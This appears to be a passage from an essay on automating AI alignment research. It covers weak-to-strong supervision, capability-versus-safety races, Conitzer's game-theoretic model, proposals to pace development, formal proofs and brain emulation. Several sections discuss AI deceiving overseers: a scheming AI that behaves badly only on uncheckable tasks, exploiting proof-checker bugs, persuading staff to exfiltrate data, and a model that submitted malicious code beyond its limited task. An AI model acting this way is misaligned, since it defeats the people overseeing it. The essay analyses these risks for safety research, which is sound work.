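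Carlsmith gives the example of physics problems at three levels of difficulty, where people can judge answers only at the first two. They could train an AI on the first level and test it on the second. Good results on the second would be some evidence that the AI would also do well on the third. A scheming AI could defeat this test by behaving badly only on the third.

One way to study this is weak-to-strong supervision, the problem Anthropic gave its nine agents. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) points out that the weak teacher becomes even less reliable when the material is unfamiliar as well as difficult, as it would be for people supervising a superhuman system. It proposes using several weak teachers and letting the strong model learn which to rely on, starting with examples on which they all agree. That should help if the teachers make different mistakes,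 but if they all make the same one, they will agree on a wrong answer.

*Trust Functions* (2026) describes a way to predict which of a weak model's answers are correct from the model's internal workings. A stronger model then trains only on the answers predicted to be correct. Repeating this over several generations, with each newly trained model teaching a stronger one, worked better than having the first model teach the strongest one directly. This is encouraging for bootstrapping, but such a predictor normally has to learn from cases where somebody knows the right answers.

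For alignment research, it is hard to find an easier task that is close enough to the real one. Bowkis and colleagues consider an AI that has to design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. People could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since those predictions are easy to check. But if those tests don't measure honesty, the AI will learn to predict the results of flawed tests. Good performance on other tasks without clear rules, such as writing, doesn't prove that the AI can design a good experiment either, because people can judge writing fairly well and have trained models on those judgements.

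People also need a way to tell whether the training has carried over to the real task. They would need either a theory good enough to predict what an AI will learn, which doesn't exist yet, or oversight good enough to check the AI's work on that task directly. With such oversight, generalisation would save effort, but it would still depend on solving the problem that debate and decomposition are meant to solve.

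Bowkis and colleagues propose testing all these methods on questions with known answers. Non-experts could use them to judge work that experts can already judge, or agents could attempt research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended. A method that failed these tests would be a poor choice for safety assessments. If a method passed, people would still have to decide how far to trust it on questions that no person can answer, because the tests only include questions that someone could.

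## Whether safety work can keep pace with self-improvement

Good safety research can still arrive too late. An AI that can do alignment research can also do research that makes AI systems more capable. Its makers may finish building the next system before they know how to make it safe.

Capability research is probably easier to automate because it is easier to measure. A developer can often see within hours whether a change makes a model train faster or solve more programming problems, and can reward an AI for finding such changes. A mistake usually produces a model that performs badly. In alignment research, a mistake can look like success, because a method that raises a model's score on an honesty test may only have taught the model to pass the test. The difference isn't absolute. Agents have already corrected measurable faults in small models, and some capability work, such as deciding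 what to build next, has no quick test.

### Two feedback loops

In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith describes the problem in terms of two feedback loops. In the capability loop, people and AI systems make AI more capable, and the more capable AI then does more of this work. In the safety loop, people use AI they can already handle safely to help them make stronger systems safe, judge risks and hold back development when necessary. They can then safely use more capable AI, which does better safety work.

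People stay safe as long as the most capable AI remains within what Carlsmith calls the safety range. To keep it there, they can expand the range faster than capability grows, or restrain capability. Carlsmith points out that restraint also slows the safety loop, because people can't use more capable AI for safety work if they haven't built it.

AI can greatly speed up alignment research and still leave people worse off if it speeds up capability research even more. Suppose the most capable AI has an ability of 100 on the invented scale used earlier, and people can safely handle systems of up to 120. Without help from AI, both figures rise by 10 a year, so the margin stays at 20. AI then makes capability research ten times as fast and alignment research four times as fast. Capability now rises by 100 a year and the safe limit by only 40, so the margin disappears in four months. If people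 still had to do all the alignment research themselves, it would disappear in less than three months.

Carlsmith thinks that if AI speeds up capability research but not safety work, people will probably soon have systems they can't control, unless they hold back development a great deal. He sees this as a reason to try hard to automate alignment research. He also says it is an open question where the capability loop leads and how quickly.

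### How far AI development is automated

Experts disagree about whether AI self-improvement is about to speed up. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. According to the report, some observers expect AI companies to automate their research fully, perhaps causing a rapid rise in capability, while others see AI as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

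Anthropic published figures on its own work in June 2026. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In April it made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought this work would have taken a person four years.

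These figures have limitations. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and not their quality. Another copy of Claude judged whether the coding tasks had succeeded. People had put off the work on the fixes, so the fixes didn't save the company four years. The company also warns that Claude's fifty-twofold speed-up in the small-model training test, up from about threefold a year earlier, depends on how inefficient the original code was. It doesn't mean Anthropic can train its real models fifty times as fast.

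Anthropic relies mainly on public tests to measure how quickly the models themselves are improving. The length of the software tasks that models can complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Automation could have caused this acceleration, but so could more computing power or more staff.

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI is automating some parts of research and development. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

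The company uses AI heavily, so low use doesn't explain the lack of acceleration. According to the same safety report, as cited in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI writes more than 75% of the lab's production code. The share of code changes in which AI did roughly three-quarters of the work rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. But about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

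Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* that AI agents at the lab now control part of its computing budget and use it to run experiments for the next Gemini model. The company has not disclosed how much of the budget they control. In an interview published in late November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He also said that full recursive self-improvement was still far away, so he was evidently using the term more loosely, for AI that helps people build its successors.

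AI could be a major factor in progress without making it faster. If each improvement takes more work to find than the last, a company needs more research labour to keep the same pace, and AI may be supplying it. The situation could also have changed between the period the October report covers and the interview. If the index and the interview remark do conflict, the index is better evidence, because the remark came from the head of a lab that is promoting its new models. However, the index is also the company's own.

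Neither company's evidence shows that AI can keep improving AI capabilities without people. But steady progress so far is weak evidence of what will happen when people do much less of the work. Under Amdahl's law, most of the acceleration would come once AI does nearly all of the work, which might leave developers little time to expand safety work after they notice it.

### Whether companies would use AI labour for safety

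Even if human-level AI could do the alignment research in time, the companies that own it would have to assign it to that work. Most human researchers at AI companies now work on capabilities. A company willing to assign most of its human-level AI systems to alignment could assign most of its researchers to it today. If it holds back because a rival is only a few months behind, it will probably have the same reason to hold back when its AI reaches human level.

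Companies can reply that present systems are much less dangerous than human-level ones will be, so they should change priorities later. That is a reasonable policy, but outsiders have little reason to rely on it unless the company says in advance what would make it change priorities and how much of its AI labour it would then move to safety work. Carlsmith worries that a plan to use AI for safety could give people an excuse to continue dangerous development and distract them from efforts to slow it down.

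AI companies' published commitments leave it uncertain whether safety work can keep pace with self-improvement. OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team less than a year after promising it a large share of computing power. Anthropic writes that it would expect to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. This commitment covers the speed of development but not the share of AI labour that goes to safety, and nobody yet has a reliable way to verify that other developers have slowed down.

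A small share might be enough, though. If a company devotes 5% of its research labour to alignment and AI multiplies all its labour by 100, alignment gets 100 times as much labour as before, even though its share stays the same. Whether this is enough depends on how much harder alignment becomes as the systems improve.

Alignment might also gain more than capability research from the same increase in labour. Capability researchers often need large training runs to test their ideas, and adding researchers doesn't add chips. Anthropic expects that if AI becomes able to build its own successors, the supply of computing power and how efficiently AI uses it will determine how fast AI improves. Many alignment experiments need much less computing power, such as the half-hour trials that Chen and colleagues ran on a single processor. But experiments on faults that appear only in the largest models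 need the same chips as capability research. Running thousands of copies of an AI researcher also takes computing power that the company could use to train its next model or serve its customers.

Moving labour to alignment could do a lot of good while slowing capability progress only moderately. If the company in the example raised alignment's share from 5% to 50%, it would have ten times as much alignment labour and slightly more than half as much capability labour. If progress were proportional to labour, its next model would take about 1.9 times as long. A company with a long lead might accept that delay, but one whose nearest rival was two months behind would expect to lose its lead and might doubt that the move would make anyone safer.

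### Conitzer's game

Conitzer uses game theory to examine this kind of rivalry. Two players, such as companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player that starts gets a benefit of 1 that the other doesn't share, but also causes an expected damage of r to both players. If the risks add up and both players start, each suffers an expected damage of 2r.

The table shows what one player, here called the developer, gets in each case. The rival's position is the same.

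| Who starts | Developer's payoff | r = 1/4 | r = 3/4 | r = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 − 2r | 1/2 | −1/2 | −2 |
| Only the developer | 1 − r | 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/2 |
| Only the rival | −r | −1/4 | −3/4 | −3/2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With r at 3/4, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival starts, the developer loses 1/2 by starting and 3/4 by holding back. If the rival holds back, the developer gains 1/4 by starting and nothing by holding back. Starting is better for the developer in both cases, and the rival reasons the same way. Both therefore start and each loses 1/2, though neither would have lost anything if both had held back.

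The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if r is between 1/2 and 1. Below 1/2, both players still start, but both are better off for it. With r at 1/4, for example, each gains 1/2. Above 1, as with r at 3/2, neither starts, because starting does a player more harm than good whatever the other player does.

Most people at the event Conitzer attended would have put r far above 3/2. If they are right and the risks add up, companies that keep going are either mistaken about the risk or expect benefits that the model leaves out.

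However, a second self-improvement process may not add to the risk of the first. Perhaps recursive self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. In that case, each player gets 1 − r if both start. If r is 3/2 and one player starts, the other loses 1/2 by starting too and 3/2 by holding back. If one player holds back, the other loses 1/2 by starting and nothing by holding back. Each player therefore does best by making the same choice as the other.

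Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, so neither wants to try alone. Conitzer prefers to imagine two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles and the house is flammable, it burns down anyway, so the other might as well enjoy candles too. Both would be better off without candles, but they may go on lighting them out of habit, even when the only candles on sale are suddenly much larger. Conitzer suggests that AI developers might start self-improvement in the same way, because each is used to the others pushing ahead.

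When the risks don't add up at all, the game is never a prisoner's dilemma. If r is below 1, both players start and both gain, and if r is above 1, the game is a stag hunt. Conitzer thinks the truth is probably somewhere between the two versions. If a second process adds half as much risk as the first, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when r is between 2/3 and 1, and a stag hunt when r is between 1 and 2. When r is above 2, neither player starts.

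In a stag hunt, a developer that knows its rival is holding back will want to hold back too, so reliable inspections might be enough to sustain an agreement. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would gain by going ahead even if it were certain that its rival was holding back, so an agreement would also need penalties. Anthropic's offer to slow down if others verifiably do so fits a stag hunt. But the company also writes that the incentive to break such an agreement quietly would be enormous, because whoever continued could take the lead, which sounds more like a prisoner's dilemma.

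The players may also disagree about r. If the risks aren't additive, one optimist is enough to make everyone start. A rival that puts r at 1/4 will start whatever anyone else does, and a developer that puts it at 3/2 will then start as well. Having more players makes it more likely that at least one is an optimist, and Conitzer names four smaller companies working on self-improvement in addition to the large ones.

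Partial progress on safety could make matters worse. When the risks add up, players who face an r of 3/2 hold back and lose nothing. If alignment research lowers r to 3/4, both start and each loses 1/2. If it lowers r to 1/4, both start and each gains 1/2. Research that makes self-improvement just safe enough for each developer to gain by starting alone can therefore do harm unless something else holds them back. The game leaves out a great deal, including any chance for the players to change their minds. Conitzer points out that real developers may never face a clear decision about whether to start, though they could create one by agreeing on a red line.

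### Proposals to make time

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They warned that AI might soon improve faster than people could understand or control it, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They said industry, government and society might need "the option to buy time". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reprinted the letter in his newsletter and listed the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence among its supporters.

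An option to slow down is easier to agree on than an actual slowdown, because people can support having the option even if they disagree about the present danger. The letter therefore leaves the hardest decisions for later. Anthropic writes that a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. Conitzer's working group tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with self-improvement, and filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from fixing weaknesses in computer security to deeply understanding how to align more advanced AI. One person declined to take part because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list.

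Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants US legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. A company with a much stronger new model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

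The wait applies to the step that matters most for the capability loop, and it would leave time for safety work with the new model. The faster that work went, the more the wait would help. In the earlier example, where AI made alignment research four times as fast, the margin of safety shrank by 60 points a year. If capability stood still during the wait, the margin would grow by 40 points a year, so a 90-day wait would make up for the margin lost in 60 days of development. If people still did all the alignment research, it would make up for only ten days. In practice, capability wouldn't stand still, because people and older models could keep working on it.

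Ninety days is a long time for AI agents. In that time, they could repeat the 60-hour attempt to align an unfinished Opus model 36 times in a row. It is also longer than the month or so of lead time in Redwood Research's hopeful estimate for handing over safety work to AI, though that estimate assumed a good start. But ninety days is fairly short for human evaluators. METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report appeared in October and November. An evaluator inside the company could start sooner, but would have little time to follow up a worrying result.

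A company could also avoid the wait by making several small improvements, none of which counted as "much stronger". Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Requiring a wait for every new model would have been unworkable at that pace, but requiring one only for large jumps would depend on a measure of capability that companies had reason to dispute. Regulators could reduce the problem by adding up all improvements since the last wait.

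According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Large companies can afford evaluators and legal departments more easily than start-ups can. But waiting before using a much stronger model would mainly hold back the companies that have the strongest models, so it is hard to explain as an attempt to protect them. The objection is stronger against the power to block training, which officials or established companies could use against a newcomer.

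Foreign competition is a more serious problem for any national law. Anthropic thinks an effective slowdown in development would probably be good if it were possible, but warns that it could make everyone less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. It says a company that paused alone would mostly change who was in the lead. A lasting slowdown would need several companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and earlier arms-control systems took decades to build.

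Carlsmith suggests that AI could help with the checking by designing ways to monitor chips, and inspections that reveal whether a developer is keeping an agreement without exposing its other secrets. He notes that AI might become useful for coordination before it is capable enough for alignment research, and could then help gain the time that research needs.

If people can hold development back only for a limited time, Carlsmith sees a case for saving the delay until AI reaches the "sweet spot", when a month would allow far more research than it would today. But he thinks earlier attempts to slow down could make later ones easier, by giving companies and governments practice and getting the necessary systems built. He also finds it reasonable to doubt developers who race toward disaster and promise to stop at the last moment.

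A wait of 60 to 90 days is far too short for those who think AI can't help much with alignment until people have made radical progress themselves. According to Carlsmith, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, thought in early 2024 that people at their current level of ability should not attempt technical alignment at all. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first, which would probably require a worldwide pause of many years.

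## Starting without a friendly general AI

One of several ways to start without a friendly general AI is to enhance human researchers, who might then not need an AI helper. People could also use AI systems that do only limited jobs, or accept only results that a simple program can check, no matter who or what produced them. Under either of the last two proposals, people could use a very capable AI for safety research without first making it friendly.

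### Limited services in place of a general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that people could get the benefits of superintelligence from a large collection of AI services, each doing a bounded task. A service can have broad knowledge even though its task is narrow. A machine translation system, for example, might need to know a lot about chemistry, history and psychology, but its task is only to turn one text into another, and the task then ends. Acquiring resources or resisting shutdown wouldn't help it translate.

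One of the services would develop new services. AI would still improve AI, but separate tools would design chips, look for better training methods and run tests, and no single system would rewrite itself. According to Drexler, the worry about whether Good's machine would be "docile enough" comes from assuming that one agent does all the improving. Without a seed AI, nobody would have to make one friendly or keep its successors friendly.

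Drexler also suggests a way to use systems that nobody trusts. People would put a safety question to many systems with different training, knowledge and roles. Some would propose answers and others would look for faults, and none would remember earlier questions. A deceptive answer would get through only if every critic accepted it. If each of ten critics had an independent 30% chance of exposing a deception, at least one would do so about 97% of the time. If they all shared the same blind spots, that chance could be as low as 30%. The method therefore needs real differences between systems, and people also have to recognise which criticisms are sound.

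If the only capable AI were an opaque system that people distrusted, Drexler proposes going back to an earlier copy and repeating its development with a different aim. Many systems would compete to produce the smallest program that could learn a wide range of test tasks, such as translation, chemical synthesis and theorem proving. Competing on size would strip out whatever the program didn't need for learning, including the knowledge of the human world that a harmful plan would require. For example, a program can play Go superbly without knowing that it is playing a game. This looks like a promising way to get a harmless theorem prover, but less promising for alignment research, because people would have to teach the program how AI systems might deceive their makers and how the makers try to catch them, which is the sort of knowledge they had just removed.

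The proposal also depends on how much alignment research people can divide into bounded tasks. Drexler argues that many different systems could automate biomedical research without anyone having to define human welfare. But a medical trial eventually shows whether a drug works, while in alignment somebody has to decide which experiments matter and what they show, taken together, about the next system. If people do this, they limit the pace of the research, as Amdahl's law predicts. If a coordinating service does it, that service needs a broad view of the project and the systems under study, and it begins to resemble the general researcher that the proposal was meant to avoid. Drexler accepts that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that services might interact in ways that produce agent-like behaviour.

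Developments since 2019 have been mixed for Drexler's proposal. He saw little practical reason to build general agents that direct and modify themselves, but the leading systems of 2026 are general models, and the nine agents in Anthropic's experiment did better when they planned their own work. Still, those agents worked on a set problem for a set score, which is fairly close to a service. However, an AI given a limited task may still act outside it. Mythos 5 was doing a limited exercise when it submitted malicious code to a real software project. Drexler could fairly reply that developers should also restrict a service's access to the outside world, whereas Mythos 5 had open access to the internet.

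Even well-behaved services would not remove the danger from other people's AI. A service that can develop any kind of AI can also develop a dangerous agent, and Drexler expects somebody will build one unless others prevent it. The hope is that very capable services come first, so that people can use them to work on the control problem before they face such an agent.

### Proofs that need no trust in their author

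People can safely use an answer from a dishonest AI if they can check it without relying on anything the AI tells them. Mathematics comes closest to allowing this. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that every step in a formal proof goes back to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Mathematicians now write most such proofs in a language called Lean. A fairly small program checks the steps in the same way whether they came from a mathematician, a guess or a dishonest AI.

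Until recently, formal proofs took too much labour to help much here. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about packing spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026, Claude produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. According to Anthropic, people wrote only one line of the Lean code, the statement of the theorem.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the release consisted of a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. Reading one line every ten seconds for eight hours a day, a person would need about sixteen years to finish the Lean code. The next day,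 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof was correct.

They checked four things, following a list that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), eight days before the proof appeared. The formal statement has to mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, the code has to compile, it has to prove exactly that statement, and the proof has to be valid. Experts had already vetted the statement, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same proof file, and several independent checkers accepted it. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), gives the file size as 61.6 gigabytes. One checker took 27 minutes and 42 seconds, and another took 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

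So people no longer have to trust the author, but they do have to trust the checkers, and checkers can have bugs. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a flaw that let a malicious program get a proof of any statement accepted, true or false, according to the release notes (Lean, 2026). The security company Trail of Bits, with help from GPT-5.6, found another problem, in which two parts of Lean gave different answers about the same piece of text (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). Anything follows from a contradiction, so the company could "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, although a routine check would have revealed that the proof relied on an extra assumption.

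An AI that wanted to mislead people could look for such bugs itself. The best protection is to use several checkers written by different people, because a false proof would then have to get past all of them. Two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof also come with a formal proof, assuming set theory, that they can't accept a false one. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". That is true for anyone who hasn't studied the proof, but relying on programs that experts can inspect and replace is much safer than relying on the AI that wrote the proof.

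### Why safety is harder to prove than a theorem

Proving that an AI is safe first requires an exact definition of "safe". Buzzard's post shows how easily a formal statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, but a Lean version that looks right covers every "natural number", which in Lean includes zero. That version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It still compiles, since Lean accepts a false statement if no proof of it is given.

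Mathematicians usually notice a mistake like this when nobody can prove the false statement. A mistake in a definition of safety could just as easily make the statement true but too weak. For example, "Every plan the AI carries out has passed a review" is true even if the review approves every plan. An AI could prove this statement, and the checker would correctly accept the proof.

Long definitions make such mistakes harder to find. Buzzard describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a very large theorem in algebra, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. He hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked one particular important part of them. He writes that by far the best evidence that the statement is right is that an AI system proved it. A proof would be much weaker evidence for a definition of safety, because an AI could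 also be proved to meet a definition that was too weak. The definition might also need to cover harm, consent and deception, which people understand less precisely than they understand groups.

People could ask an AI to translate their ordinary description of safety into Lean, but they would have to check the translation. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that removing the ambiguities from ordinary mathematical language is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. That result concerns the worst cases, and experts often translate particular statements correctly. But the paper gives real examples of AI mistranslations, and passing Lean's checker doesn't show that a translation keeps the original meaning. The Riemann proof avoided this difficulty because experts had agreed on the formal statement before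 Claude began.

A proof also applies only to the model of the world it assumes. This doesn't matter for the Riemann hypothesis, because it is about numbers, which are fully determined by their definitions. But an AI runs on physical machines and deals with people. Suppose a laboratory proves that no data can leave a computer through its network connection. The theorem is still true if the AI persuades an employee to carry the data out, because the model doesn't include employees. To include them, the laboratory would need exact assumptions about what an AI can persuade people to do, and nobody knows enough to state them.

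Proofs can still help with parts of the problem. Drexler points out that some practical operating systems already have mathematically proven security guarantees. Such software could make it harder for an untrusted AI to escape, as long as the hardware meets the proof's assumptions. Researchers could also let an untrusted AI prove theorems about alignment, such as those about agents that trust their successors. But the researchers would still have to judge for themselves whether a theorem applied to the system they were about to build.

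### Emulated and enhanced researchers

Whole brain emulation would use a human mind running on a computer, instead of an AI, to do the research. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole brain emulation*, describe it as a hypothetical future technology and expect copyable brains to have a large economic effect. With enough computing power, people could run many fast copies of one researcher. At a thousand times human speed, each copy would do nearly three years of thinking in a day.

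Emulations appeal on safety grounds because their values would already be human. Their makers could choose someone they knew to be honest, and wouldn't have to work out how to give a machine good aims. Bostrom considers this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 27*, he points out that reproducing a person's values might take a more exact emulation than reproducing their ability to do a job. A crude emulation might therefore be an excellent programmer but no longer care about other people. Human nature is also an imperfect model, since people are often unkind.

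A modified emulation's behavior is also harder to predict. An unmodified copy would be faster than the original researcher but no cleverer. If alignment needs an idea that nobody at human level will have, the makers would have to improve the emulation's mind, and they would then have less reason to trust it.

Bostrom also worries that people might go through two dangerous transitions, first the arrival of emulations and then the arrival of superintelligent AI. The later transition could well be safer than it would have been without emulations. Emulations would already be numerous and fast, so a new AI would have less of an advantage over those trying to control it, and the group that led in emulation might have time to build AI without much competition. Bostrom concludes that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but the total effect is unclear if a second one follows.

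Suppose, for illustration, that building superintelligent AI directly carries a 30% risk of catastrophe and introducing emulations carries a 10% risk. Starting with emulations is then safer only if it reduces the later risk from AI to less than about 22%.

Work on emulation could also backfire before it succeeded, because what researchers learned about the brain might let others build AI that copied some of its workings but had no particular person's values. Bostrom thinks promoting emulation makes more sense for people who worry less about this risk, who are pessimistic about solving the control problem without help, and who expect emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time. The last condition looks unrealistic now, since AI systems already do a substantial share of AI research and nobody has emulated a human brain.

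An emulated researcher would probably also have rights. Drexler argues that people should treat emulations of human beings as persons, and that failing to do so would risk doing them grave harm. If an emulation is a person, its makers could hardly reset it after each task or delete unneeded copies, so they would lose some of the advantages people have in supervising a human-level AI.

Enhancing living researchers avoids some of these difficulties, because they would think at roughly human speed and their colleagues could judge their characters in the usual ways. On the invented scale, enhancement raises *h*, the ability of the best human researchers, and how much that helps depends on where the difficulty lies. Suppose enhanced researchers reach 130. Under A(c) = 0.9c, ordinary people could already start a series that reaches superintelligence, and enhancement would save only two of the 22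 steps. Under A(c) = c²/125, enhanced researchers could make systems safe only up to about 127, so the series would still stall.

Enhancement would matter most if the main obstacle were just above the human level. For example, making any system above 105 safe might take an ability of at least 125, because such systems could fool a less able examiner. Ordinary researchers could then make systems safe only up to 105. Enhanced researchers at 130 could go further, and if A(c) were 0.9c from there on, each system could help make the next one safe.

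The drawback is that enhancing researchers would probably require a long pause in AI development. Governments and companies would have to agree on that pause and enforce it before the enhanced researchers could begin work.
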